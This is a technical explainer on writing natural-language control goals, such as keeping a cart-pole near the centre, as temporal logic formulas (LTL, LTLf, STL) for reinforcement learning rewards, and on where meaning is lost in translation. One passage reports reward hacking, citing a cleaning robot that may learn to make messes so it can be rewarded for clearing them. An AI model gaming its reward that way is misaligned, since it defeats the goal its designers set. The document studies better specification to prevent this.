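# Translating Natural-Language Control Goals into Temporal Logic for Reward Design

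## The cart, the logic and the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent acts on a system, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to choose the rule that produces those numbers, called the reward function, and it is usually the only statement of the goal that the agent gets. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about events over time, such as that something happens eventually, always, or until something else happens. Researchers in robotics and control have combined the two. A person states a goal in English, a translator (a human or a program) writes it as a temporal logic formula, a fixed procedure turns the formula into a reward, and the agent trains on that reward.

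The example is a cart on a track with a pole balanced on the cart, and the goal is "eventually the cart stays near the centre".

### The cart and its usual reward

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described the task, and students of reinforcement learning have practised on it ever since. Most now use the version in Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. Its *Cart Pole* page sets out the rules. The cart runs on a frictionless track and carries the pole on a hinge with no motor, so the only way to keep the pole up is to move the cart underneath it.

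The state consists of the cart's position x, its velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical, and the pole's angular velocity. At every step the agent must push the cart left or right with a fixed force, so even a well-balanced cart jitters. Each attempt, or episode, begins with all four values drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre. If neither happens, the environment cuts the episode off at 500 steps. In docs.rs' *cartpole.rs*, a Rust version that mirrors Gymnasium's, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a full episode lasts ten seconds.

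The usual reward is 1 for every step, including the one that ends the episode, so the best possible total is 500. Position affects this reward only through the limit at 2.4, so a cart that balances its pole at x = 2 for the whole ten seconds earns the same 500 as one that never leaves the middle. Anyone who wants the cart near the centre has to write a different reward.

### Policy, return and the Markov assumption

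A policy is the agent's rule for acting. Written π(a | s), it is the probability of choosing action a in state s, so a cart policy comes down to one number per state, the chance of pushing right. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. What the agent tries to make large is the expected discounted return, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way for a task with no fixed end:

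$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The average is over the randomness in both the system and the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the return. Balancing for the full 500 steps gives a return of about 99.3, of which 63.4 comes from the first hundred steps. Discounting keeps the return finite even over infinitely many steps, but it also favors earlier rewards, whether or not the person does.

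Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same cart, closer to the original. It gives 0 on every step except the one where the pole or the cart goes out of bounds, which gives −1. Without discounting, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 400 both score −1. With γ = 0.99, the early fall scores about −0.90 and the late one about −0.02. So the discount factor helps define the goal here, although it looks like a technical setting.

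Both rewards are Markov rewards, meaning that the number depends only on the present state and action:

$$r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$$

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argue in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that this assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. Suppose the cart has to travel out past x = 1 and then come back to the middle. At x = 0 it should get no reward before the trip and full reward after it, but all four state numbers may be the same both times, in which case no function of the present state can distinguish them. Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same point with an agent that must go to a target and return to where it started, since the reward would need a memory of which leg the agent is on. "Stay near the centre for three seconds" has the same problem because the state contains no clock.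 The general solution is to add the missing memory to the state, and one way to do this is with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress.

### Traces, predicates and three operators

A trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the system passes through as it runs. A predicate is a true-or-false test on one state. For example, *near* is true when |x| < 0.5, meaning the cart is within 0.5 of the centre. Temporal operators combine predicates into statements about whole traces.

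- F p, "eventually p", is true at step t if p is true at step t or at some later step.
- G p, "always p", is true at step t if p is true at step t and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q", is true at step t if q is true at some step t′, where t′ is t or later, and p is true at every step from t up to but not including t′.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies these definitions to infinite traces, and its variant LTLf applies them to finite ones, such as a 500-step episode.

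F and G come from Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which counts the present as part of the future, unlike the older tense logic it adapts. F *near* is therefore true if the cart is near the centre now. Every episode starts with the cart within 0.05 of the centre, so every trace satisfies F *near* before the agent has pushed anything.

"Until" is also stricter in temporal logic than in English. For p U q to be true, q has to happen at some point, so it is not enough for p to hold forever. Once q has happened, p can be true or false.

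G p is the same as "not F not p", so in this logic p fails to be always true exactly when it is eventually false. Leslie Lamport, who attended a Stanford seminar on Pnueli's logic around 1978, recalls in a note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* that this confused people a good deal.

To illustrate the definitions, this invented trace gives the cart's distance from the centre once a second for seven seconds. *Inside* means that the distance is below 1. Each entry shows whether the formula is true at that second, based on the trace from then to the end.

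| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *near* | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| F *near* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G *near* | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *inside* U *near* | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At second 2 the until formula is false, although the cart does come back, because on the way it drifts out to 1.1. Operators also nest. F G *near* is true at second 0, since there is a second, the fifth, from which the cart is near for the rest of the trace. (G F *near*, with the letters swapped, is a different requirement.)

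### What signal temporal logic adds

Plain LTL does not measure time in seconds. "Eventually" may mean after one step or after a million, and the basic propositions are either true or false, with no numbers inside. Pnueli recognized this limitation in his 1977 paper but deliberately set aside the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

Signal temporal logic, STL, deals with both matters. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it for quantities that vary continuously, building on earlier logics that already had time limits. Leaving out its operators about the past, the whole syntax fits on one line:

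$$\varphi ::= f(s) < c \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

A formula is a numerical test on the state, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until", where the second must come true between a and b time units from now. The timed operators F and G can be defined from these. F[a,b] φ means φ is true at some moment between a and b time units from now, and G[a,b] φ means φ is true at every moment in that window. The predicate *near* is already a numerical test, with f(s) = |x| and c = 0.5.

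In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview of the logic, Maler and Ničković give an example from electronics with almost the same structure as the cart goal. After a trigger, a signal has to drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. They also warn that their "until" differs slightly from the usual one in LTL. In their version of "p until q", p need not hold at the starting moment, so two tools can interpret the same U operator differently.

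For the cart, F[0,5] G[0,2] *near* means that within five seconds the cart begins a stretch of at least two seconds near the centre. The trace in the table satisfies the formula because the cart is near the centre from second 5 to second 7, and second 5 is the latest the stretch can begin. If the 5 in the formula were a 4, the same trace would violate it. An observer needs 5 + 2 = 7 seconds of data to decide whether a trace satisfies the formula. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) call this the formula's horizon length in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Seven seconds is 350 steps, which fits inside a 500-step episode. STL also has a numerical score, called robustness, for the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula.

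*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) applies STL to this same cart. Its formula is G(|x| < 0.1 ∧ |θ| < 12°), where θ is the pole's angle, which means the cart must always stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole must always stay upright. The controller planned ahead with a learned model of the cart and chose pushes to make the formula's robustness large. It also earned the full 200 points of the ordinary reward (the older version of the task stopped at 200 steps), although that reward played no part in choosing the pushes.

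### Why use formulas, and since when

The main motive was that agents exploit badly written rewards, a problem usually called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) repeats a well-known example in which an office-cleaning robot, rewarded for each mess it clears up, may learn to make messes first. Jothimurugan and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the fact that a hand-written reward has to both define the task and give the agent enough intermediate reward to learn at all. A number added to help the agent learn can make the reward define the wrong task.

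A formula does only the first job. Its definition settles, for every possible trace, whether the trace counts as a success, and two requirements combine with a plain "and". The natural objective is then the satisfaction probability, the chance that a policy π produces a trace on which the formula φ is true:

$$J^{\varphi}(\pi) = \Pr(\text{a trace produced by } \pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi)$$

This is a different quantity from the discounted return. Standard learning algorithms maximise the return, so somebody still has to design a reward for which maximising the return also satisfies the formula.

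Attaching rewards to temporal formulas predates most of this literature. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus and colleagues, 1996) assigned values to formulas and gave an algorithm that enlarges the state space until the reward becomes Markov again. This was for planning, where the planner already has a model of the system. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) built a reward from an automaton for an LTL formula and let the agent learn without knowing the transition probabilities.

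The use of STL for reward design is usually dated to 2016, when Aksaray and colleagues published their method. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint by much the same group (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, October 2015), already contained the idea. Li and colleagues followed in December 2016 with work on robots whose positions and motions vary continuously. They wanted STL's numerical tests without its compulsory time limits, which can be hard to choose for a task such as putting a beer in the fridge, so they devised a related logic called truncated linear temporal logic. One of their test tasks gave a robot arm the same goal as the cart, to "eventually always stay" at a goal while avoiding obstacles.

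### From intention to policy

The whole procedure is a chain of five things joined by four steps:

intention → sentence → formula → reward → policy

The intention is what the person wants the system to do, whether or not the sentence states it. Suppose the person wants the cart to settle near the middle fairly soon and stay there, with the pole up throughout. Meaning can change at each of the four steps.

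1. **Intention to sentence.** The person puts the wish into words. "Eventually the cart stays near the centre" has no mention of the pole, and no number for "near" or for how soon.
2. **Sentence to formula.** A translator has to supply what the logic requires and English does not: a threshold such as 0.5, an order for the operators, time limits or the lack of them. F G *near* and F[0,5] G[0,2] *near* are both defensible, and they accept different traces.
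3. **Formula to reward.** The formula classifies whole traces, while the learning algorithm wants a number at every step. Robustness and reward machines are two ways across, and neither is guaranteed to rank policies exactly as the satisfaction probability does.
4. **Reward to policy.** Training produces whatever policy the algorithm happens to find, on the simulated or real cart it practised with. That policy may fall short of the best return, and it may behave differently from starting positions it seldom met.

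The exactness of temporal logic helps once the formula is written, because a computer can then check a trace against a definition. The first two steps can be checked only against the person's intention, and a high return at the end of training is not evidence that either step went well.

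## Writing the cart goal as a formula

Let p stand for *near*, the test that the cart is within 0.5 of the centre. Combining p with the operators F and G gives four plausible formulas for the goal: F p, G F p, F G p and G p. The easiest way to tell them apart is to try them on carts that behave differently.

### Four carts and four formulas

Four example carts run forever. The first never leaves the 0.5 band around the centre. The second starts outside the band, enters it and stays there. The third keeps entering and leaving the band forever. The fourth is inside the band once, then leaves and never returns.

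| Behaviour | F p | G F p | F G p | G p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inside | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outside at first, then inside for good | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In and out without end | yes | yes | no | no |
| Inside once, then gone | yes | no | no | no |

The table has a staircase shape because each formula implies the one to its left. If G p is true, p holds at every step from step 0 on, so F G p is true. If F G p is true, p holds at every step from some step k on. For any step t, p then holds at the later of t and k, so G F p is true. If G F p is true, p holds at least once from step 0 on, so F p is true.

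The formula F G p is called persistence, and G F p is called recurrence. Persistence lets the cart leave the band any finite number of times, as long as it eventually stays inside permanently. Recurrence only requires the cart to always come back, so it may keep leaving forever.

F G p is the natural reading of "eventually stays". "Stays" describes an unbroken condition, which is G p, and "eventually" means that condition starts at some unspecified moment, so the F goes on the outside. F p only requires p to hold once. G p requires p to hold from the start, so a single wobble past 0.5 in the first second is a permanent failure, even if the cart moved that far to keep the pole from falling. G F p is an easy mistake to make, but a cart that swings from one side of the track to the other forever satisfies it, since the cart crosses the middle on every pass. In English, G F p means "the cart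 keeps coming back to the centre".

People do write one for the other. In a set of surveys published in 2024, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked 24 students for a formula about a green light that is on for a while, then goes off and remains off. Four answers had the form "always eventually not green". The paper's complaint about these answers is that they let the light flicker before it settles, but on an infinite trace they are worse than that, because the light never has to settle at all. Specialists had trouble with formulas too. Respondents recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics got about a third of the formula-writing questions wrong, although the questions concerned nothing harder than three coloured lights. (Some of them were rushing to finish in 15 minutes.)

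F G p is also awkward to train on, because no finite trace can decide it. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010), describe a three-valued reading of LTL that makes this precise. A formula is true on a finite trace if every continuation satisfies it, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. F p becomes true at the first visit to the band, and G p becomes false at the first exit. F G p and G F p always stay inconclusive, because after any finite trace the cart might still settle in the band or leave it for good. A 500-step episode is a finite trace, so the formula or its interpretation has to change.

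### Adding time limits

The usual change is to put numbers on the operators, which takes the goal into signal temporal logic:

$$F_{[0,a]}\, G_{[0,b]}\; p$$

This is the earlier F[0,5] G[0,2] *near* with letters in place of its numbers. The letter a is the latest time the hold may begin, and b is how long it must last. The inner window is measured from the start of the hold, not the start of the episode. In steps of 0.02 seconds, the earlier formula has a = 250 and b = 100.

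Both numbers add requirements that the English goal did not state. With a = 250, a cart that arrives at step 251 and never leaves fails, though it would satisfy F G p. With b = 100, a cart that holds its place for 99 steps and then slips fails as completely as one that never came near. Both numbers also have to fit within the episode together, so a + b can be at most 500.

The more serious problem is that the formula has no further conditions once the hold is over. Suppose the cart starts at x = 0 and rolls steadily to the right at 0.23 units per second with its pole upright. After two seconds it is at 0.46, still inside the band, so it has completed the hold. It crosses 0.5 at step 109 and is at 2.3 when the episode ends. This cart moves away from the centre for the entire ten seconds, yet it satisfies a formula intended to mean "stays near the centre". It is the cart from the bottom row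 of the table, inside once and then gone, which F G p rejects. Gymnasium makes the problem worse by starting every episode in the middle, so the cart can complete the hold without first having to reach the band.

If the person meant "stays until the end", the formula should reach the end. Let T be the last step, 500 here. To be inside from some step no later than a until T is the same as to be inside at every step from a to T, so the outer operator drops out and one timed "always" is left:

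$$G_{[a,T]}\; p$$

With a = 250, this formula requires the cart to be inside for the last five seconds, so the drifting cart fails. It still doesn't constrain the first five seconds, which is consistent with "eventually".

*Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap, 2022) uses windows like these in a cart-pole task. The cart has to be within 0.2 of x = 0.5 from step 400 to step 500, and within 0.2 of x = −0.5 from step 900 to step 1000, with limits on the pole's angle and angular velocity in both windows. The formula constrains 202 of the first 1,001 time points. At the others, such as step 700, it puts no condition on the cart or the pole. The paper's reward steers the agent between the windows, but anyone who tests a trace against the formula alone would pass a controller that lets the pole swing between them.

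The timed version of recurrence, G[0,400] F[0,100] p, means that at every step up to 400, the cart is inside the band or will enter it within two seconds, so no absence that begins in that period lasts much longer than two seconds. A cart that swings smoothly between −0.8 and 0.8 once every four seconds, starting from the middle, is inside the band for about 0.86 seconds on each pass and then outside for about 1.14. It satisfies the timed recurrence but fails F[0,250] G[0,100] p because it never stays inside for two seconds.

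### Persistence and recurrence on a finite trace

Without the time limits, applying F G p to an episode only tests whether p holds at the last step. G F p reduces to the same test. LTLf has the same operators as LTL, but on a finite trace "always" means "until the trace ends".

To prove it, call the last step n.

If F G p is true, then p holds at every step from some step j to n, so it holds at n. Conversely, suppose p holds at n. The trace from step n onward contains only that step, so G p is true there, and therefore F G p is true at step 0.

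Suppose G F p is true. Then F p is true at every step, including n. No step comes after n, so p must hold at n itself. Conversely, if p holds at n, then F p is true at every step up to and including n, so G F p is true.

De Giacomo and Vardi pointed this out in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and concluded more generally that "no direct nesting of eventually and always connectives is meaningful" in LTLf. Nesting through an "if" is still meaningful, as in "whenever the cart leaves, it later comes back." In LTLf, the middle two columns of the table no longer differ, and "stays" loses most of its meaning.

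The verdict becomes arbitrary, as the swinging cart shows. After ten seconds the cart is at x = 0, moving at about 1.26 units per second, and F G p is true. If the episode had stopped one second earlier, the cart would have been at x = 0.8 and F G p would have been false. A cart that stays at x = 1.5 for eight seconds and enters the band on step 500 passes, while one that stays at the centre from step 0 to step 499 and slips to 0.51 on step 500 fails.

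Episodes can also end early, which gives the agent an easier way to succeed. Suppose the pole topples at step 30 with the cart at x = 0.1. The episode ends there, and the last step of the trace is inside the band, so F G p is true. The formula doesn't mention the pole, but the infinite reading would at least have required the cart to stay near the centre afterwards.

The robot-arm task from Li and colleagues has the same weakness. The first part of its formula, F G (distance < 0.2), requires the arm to "eventually always stay" within 0.2 of the goal. Their logic evaluates formulas over finite trajectories, which last 200 steps in this task, so this part only tests whether the arm is within 0.2 of the goal at the last step, and its numerical score reduces to the margin at that step. The second part uses a plain "always" to keep the arm away from obstacles, so it is unaffected.

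Recurrence can fail in the opposite way, by becoming impossible to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), give a formula that fits a patrolling cart. If a means that the cart is left of −1 and b means that it is right of 1, the formula requires the cart to visit the left end at some point, and every visit to one end to be followed by a visit to the other. On an infinite trace, the cart can satisfy this by going back and forth. No finite trace satisfies it, because the last visit to either end requires a later visit to the other, so an agent trained on it in finite episodes would never succeed.

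That paper also suggests why many researchers had treated the two readings as interchangeable. It pads a finite trace with an endlessly repeated "end" marker, during which every other proposition is false, and calls a formula insensitive to infiniteness if the padding never changes its truth value. Ordinary LTL software can test this automatically. Of 18 standard templates for business processes, such as "every a is eventually followed by b", 17 passed. G p, F G p and G F p all fail because p is false throughout the padding, so ignoring the difference between the two readings is unsafe for the cart goal.

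Bauer and Haslum rely on the collapse deliberately. They work in automated planning, where a program looks for a finite list of actions that leads to a goal, and they write an ordinary end-state goal as F G α, where α describes the desired final state. This is sensible for a lift that has to deliver its passengers, because a delivered passenger stays delivered, but a cart under a moving pole does not stay in its final state by default.

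### Getting the staying back

Time limits that fit inside the episode avoid the collapse. F[0,250] G[0,100] p and G[250,500] p mean the same on a full 500-step trace as on an infinite one, since neither depends on anything after step 500. A designer can even write them in LTLf, with the operator X, "next", where X p means that p holds at the following step. Writing Xⁱ for i of these in a row, the first formula becomes

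$$\bigvee_{i=0}^{250} X^i \left( \bigwedge_{j=0}^{100} X^j p \right)$$

which reads: for some i up to 250, p holds at step i and at each of the next 100 steps. De Giacomo and colleagues write "within n steps" and "hold during" constraints in the same manner. Written out in full, this one has 251 × 101 = 25,351 copies of p, so it is something for a program to generate and not for a person to read.

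The choice of "next" operator matters when episodes can stop early. The ordinary "next" is false at the last step because no next step exists, while a variant called weak next is true there. If the pole topples at step 30 and cuts the hold short, the formula is false with the ordinary operator, whereas weak next treats the missing steps as satisfied. Mistakes about trace length were among the common mistakes in the surveys by Greenman and colleagues. Nine answers to a question about a light that alternates on and off used weak next in a way that let a one-step trace with the light on satisfy the formula.

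Another remedy keeps F G p and adds a required dwell time:

$$F\left( G\,p \;\wedge\; X^{100}\, \text{true} \right)$$

The second part, 100 ordinary "nexts" in front of a statement that is always true, requires only that at least 100 more steps exist. The whole formula is true exactly when the cart is inside at the last 101 time points, which is a stay of two seconds. The late-arriving cart now has to be inside by step 400. The swinging cart fails wherever the episode stops, and the episode in which the pole topples at step 30 also fails. The episode's length sets the only deadline, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. An episode in which the pole topples at step 150 with the cart inside throughout would still satisfy the formula, so a condition on the pole is still needed.

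The remaining option is to keep the infinite reading of F G p and supply the missing future. The simplest way is to repeat the last state forever, which is the usual convention in planning. Bauer and Haslum prove that for formulas without "next" this gives exactly the same verdicts as the finite reading, so F G p still depends only on the final step. The convention also assumes that nothing changes once the plan is over. It would treat the swinging cart as staying at x = 0 forever after step 500, when the cart would actually leave the band less than half a second later. Accepting only traces that guarantee F G p whatever happens next would rule out every trace.

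It is better to check whether the trained policy keeps the cart inside when run forever than to judge single traces. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, attempt this for neural-network controllers, using LTL with numerical predicates over infinite paths. Among other techniques, they look for a lasso, which is a path that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever, or an invariant, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it enters. If an invariant lies within |x| < 0.5 and the cart always reaches it, F G p holds regardless of episode length. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case, and their procedures sometimes return no answer. They also need the system in piecewise-linear form, but the cart's equations contain sines and cosines, so any proof would apply to an approximation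 of the cart.

### Choosing a language

The choice of logic mostly comes down to whether the task has an end and whether the person can name a deadline.

| Language | Traces | How it states "eventually stays" | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | infinite | F G p, with its full meaning | only by counting steps with X |
| LTLf | finite | F G p means "inside at the last step"; needs an added dwell time | only by counting steps with X |
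| STL | numerical signals over time | F[0,a] G[0,b] p or G[a,T] p | built in, and compulsory in the usual version |
| TLTL | finite | F G p means "inside at the last step" | optional |
| SPECTRL | finite | a sequence of two subtasks, with the same collapse | none, unless the state includes a clock |

LTL is right for a cart that is supposed to run indefinitely. It is the only one of the five in which F G p and G F p differ without numeric bounds, and it can express the patrol. However, it needs long chains of "next" to specify how soon the cart should settle, and a finite test run cannot confirm its version of the goal.

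LTLf suits tasks that finish. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use it to specify rewards because training episodes have finite length, and they concentrate on two kinds of objective, reaching something and never violating something. "Get near the centre" is the first kind, and "never go past 2.4" is the second. "Eventually stay" combines both, and needs the dwell-time formula or a step limit to mean what it appears to mean.

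STL is the natural choice when "near" and "soon" are both given as numbers. Truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), from Li and colleagues, makes the time limits optional and adds a "then" operator, which requires one thing to happen at least once before another. Optional limits have little benefit for the cart goal, because leaving them out causes the collapse again.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, took a different approach with SPECTRL, which looks more like a small programming language. It has four constructs: "achieve b" (b holds at some step), "φ ensuring b" (the agent does φ, and b holds throughout), "φ₁; φ₂" (first one task, then the other) and "φ₁ or φ₂". This is a comfortable way to write errands, such as their own cart-pole task of reaching 0.5 and then 0.0 with the pole balanced. Staying is harder.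 The closest expression is

achieve *near*; (achieve *near* ensuring *near*)

which requires a visit to the band and then a final stretch spent entirely inside it. Nothing sets a minimum length for that stretch, so it can be one step long. SPECTRL does let the designer define any true-or-false test on the state, however, and the state can include a clock. If *early* is true for the first 250 steps, then "achieve *near* ensuring (*near* or *early*)" requires the cart to be inside from step 250 to the end. The same clock works in LTLf and TLTL, as G (*early* or p), and is much shorter than 250 nested "nexts".

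For the Gymnasium cart, which has a fixed limit of 500 steps, G[250,500] p is probably the best of these formulas if five seconds is a fair deadline, because it rules out both a cart that drifts away and one that arrives on the last step. F[0,250] G[0,100] p is better only if the person wants just a two-second hold, for instance because a camera needs the cart near the centre only long enough to take a picture.

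## What the English sentence leaves open

The translator chose the 0.5 band and the five-second deadline in G[250,500] p. The sentence "eventually the cart stays near the centre" specifies neither, and another translator could defend different numbers or a formula of a different shape. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two defects of this kind. A vague sentence lacks something the formula needs, such as a threshold or a deadline. An ambiguous sentence has two or more plausible meanings. A sentence can also omit a requirement because it seemed too obvious to mention.

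### Missing numbers

"Near" doesn't specify a distance. In their cart-pole tasks, Kapoor and colleagues allowed 0.1, Saxena and colleagues allowed 0.2 around each target, and *near* as defined above allows 0.5. If the band is 0.5, a cart that settles into a swing between −0.3 and 0.3 satisfies F G p, meaning that it eventually stays near the centre. If the band is 0.1 or 0.2, the same cart leaves it on every pass, so it satisfies only G F p, meaning that it keeps returning to the centre.

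Professional requirements have the same gaps. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, using FRET, a NASA tool that generates temporal logic from a restricted form of English. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory provided the numbers, and clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion with that expert over ten weeks.

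When a requirement states no timing, the translator supplies a default. Four of the 117 distinct requirements in the dressing project had no stated timing, which FRET interprets as "eventually". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a language-model translator with the same tendency. It wrote F ("eventually") for an aerospace action that should have come at the next step. This default is weak because a robot can postpone an "eventually" action indefinitely, and no finite recording can prove that it has broken the requirement.

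A sentence that gives exact numbers can still be unclear at an endpoint. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic translator formalized each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 of them, the five versions did not all mean the same thing. One recurring cause was a pair of rules for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which leave it unclear which rule applies at exactly 200. The choice between |x| < 0.5 and |x| ≤ 0.5 hardly matters for the cart, whose position almost never equals 0.5 exactly, but a similar choice could matter for a pump, because people set pumps to round numbers.

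A time limit also needs a starting point. Take "if the cart leaves the centre, it comes back within two seconds". Counting from the departure gives

$$G_{[0,400]}\,(\neg p \rightarrow F_{[0,100]}\, p)$$

which is equivalent to the timed recurrence formula, since F[0,100] p is already true whenever the cart is inside. Counting from the start of the episode gives

$$F_{[0,400]}\,\neg p \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,100]}\, p$$

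and this one is useless on the Gymnasium cart. Every episode starts near the centre, so the right-hand side is true at step 0, and a cart that leaves for good still satisfies the formula.

The mistake is easy to make. In a worked example from Fang and colleagues, a user explains that a 30-second period begins when a signal x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The resulting formula is F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5), in which the 30 seconds begin at time 0. (The user also wanted x₂ to decrease by 0.5, and the formula requires it to be below 0.5.)

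### Requirements nobody mentioned

Suppose the pole falls in the first second and the simulator keeps running. The cart stops near x = 0, with the pole hanging beneath it, and stays there forever. This run satisfies F G p. No one who asked for a cart that stays near the centre would accept it, but neither the sentence nor the formula mentions the pole.

Gymnasium's termination rule makes the omission hard to notice. An episode ends as soon as the pole leans more than 12°, so no recording shows a cart sitting at the centre with a fallen pole. With the usual reward of 1 per step, the rule also gives the agent an incentive to keep the pole up, because a fall cuts off all future reward. A designer who replaces that reward with one based on F G p removes this incentive, perhaps without realizing it was there. The 2.4 limit on cart position has a similar effect, since F G p would allow the cart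 to travel to x = 10 and come back.

To include both conditions, let u mean that the pole is within 12° of vertical. The formula becomes

$$G_{[250,500]}\; p \;\wedge\; G_{[0,500]}\,(u \wedge |x| < 2.4)$$

If the recorded trace includes the state that ended the episode, any early ending now violates the second part. Other conditions may still be missing, such as a limit on how violently the cart moves, because no procedure can list everything a person takes for granted.

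The dressing project had the same problem. FRET can check whether any system could meet a set of requirements. In four of the six categories of requirement, Chakraborty and colleagues found failures at the first time point, which they attributed to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state. In another case, translation removed a requirement that was in the English. One sentence required the robot to listen for speech while it played audio, and another required it to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both were translated into the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot has detected speech, so a robot that never listens satisfies it.

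### Where a phrase attaches

A person who remembers the pole might write "eventually the cart stays near the centre with the pole up". The phrase "with the pole up" may describe the final stay alone, which gives F G (p ∧ u), or the whole run, which gives F G p ∧ G u. If the cart can swing a fallen pole back up, a run in which the pole falls at second 2 and is upright again from second 6 onward can satisfy the first formula but not the second.

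Linguists call this structural ambiguity, because the words are clear and only their grouping is in doubt. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, study it with a navigation command: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." Let A, B and C mean that the robot is in the region of that name. If "while avoiding A" belongs only to "reach C", the formula is

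$$\varphi_1 = F_{[0,10]}\,B \;\vee\; \left(F_{[0,10]}\,C \wedge G_{[0,10]}\,\neg A\right)$$

If the phrase belongs to the whole command, the formula is

$$\varphi_2 = F_{[0,10]}\,(B \vee C) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,10]}\,\neg A$$

A robot that drives through A at second 3 and reaches B at second 6 satisfies φ₁ and violates φ₂. No path satisfies φ₂ and violates φ₁, because φ₂ implies φ₁. The difference may not matter much if A is wet floor, but it matters a great deal if A is a stairwell.

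In a third reading, which neither formula captures, the robot must reach B or C within ten seconds and avoid A only until then. This is written ¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C). Suppose the robot reaches B at second 4 without touching A, then crosses A at second 8. Many people would say it obeyed the command, since it avoided A on the way, but it violates φ₂, which bans A for the full ten seconds.

Most translators choose one grouping and discard the others. Fushimi and colleagues keep several, in three steps.

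1. A parser analyses the grammar of the sentence. It uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with. The parser keeps up to 40 of its best parse trees, each with a score. This is called n-best parsing.
2. Fixed templates turn each tree into a draft formula. "Reach X" becomes F X, "avoid X" becomes G ¬X, "or" becomes ∨, and "while" becomes ∧. The templates never change, so different formulas can only come from different groupings.
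3. The program discards incomplete drafts and merges those that amount to the same formula, adding up their scores. It then scales the totals so that they sum to 1.

For the command above, φ₁ scores 0.68 and φ₂ scores 0.32. The scores measure how well each grouping fits the parser's model of English grammar, and don't depend on what A is or why anyone would avoid it. If the command is to reach B and then C, each within its own time limit, "while avoiding A", the reading that bans A throughout scores only 0.01. In all five ambiguous sentences tested, the top-ranked formula lets the robot cross A during some part of the task. A system that took the highest score would pick a less cautious reading every time, so the list is useful mainly if a person chooses from it.

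The evaluation has only 12 sentences, all built from the same few phrases. Seven are unambiguous, and the program returned one formula for each. The authors identified 14 readings in total for the other five by hand, and the program found exactly those 14. ChatGPT found 11 for the same five sentences. The authors wrote both the templates and the test sentences, so the perfect score shows that the method works as designed but is little evidence of how it would handle ordinary speech. The templates cannot produce the "avoid A on the way" reading, because "avoid" always covers a whole time window. The method also needs explicit time limits, so it cannot handle "eventually the cart stays near the centre".

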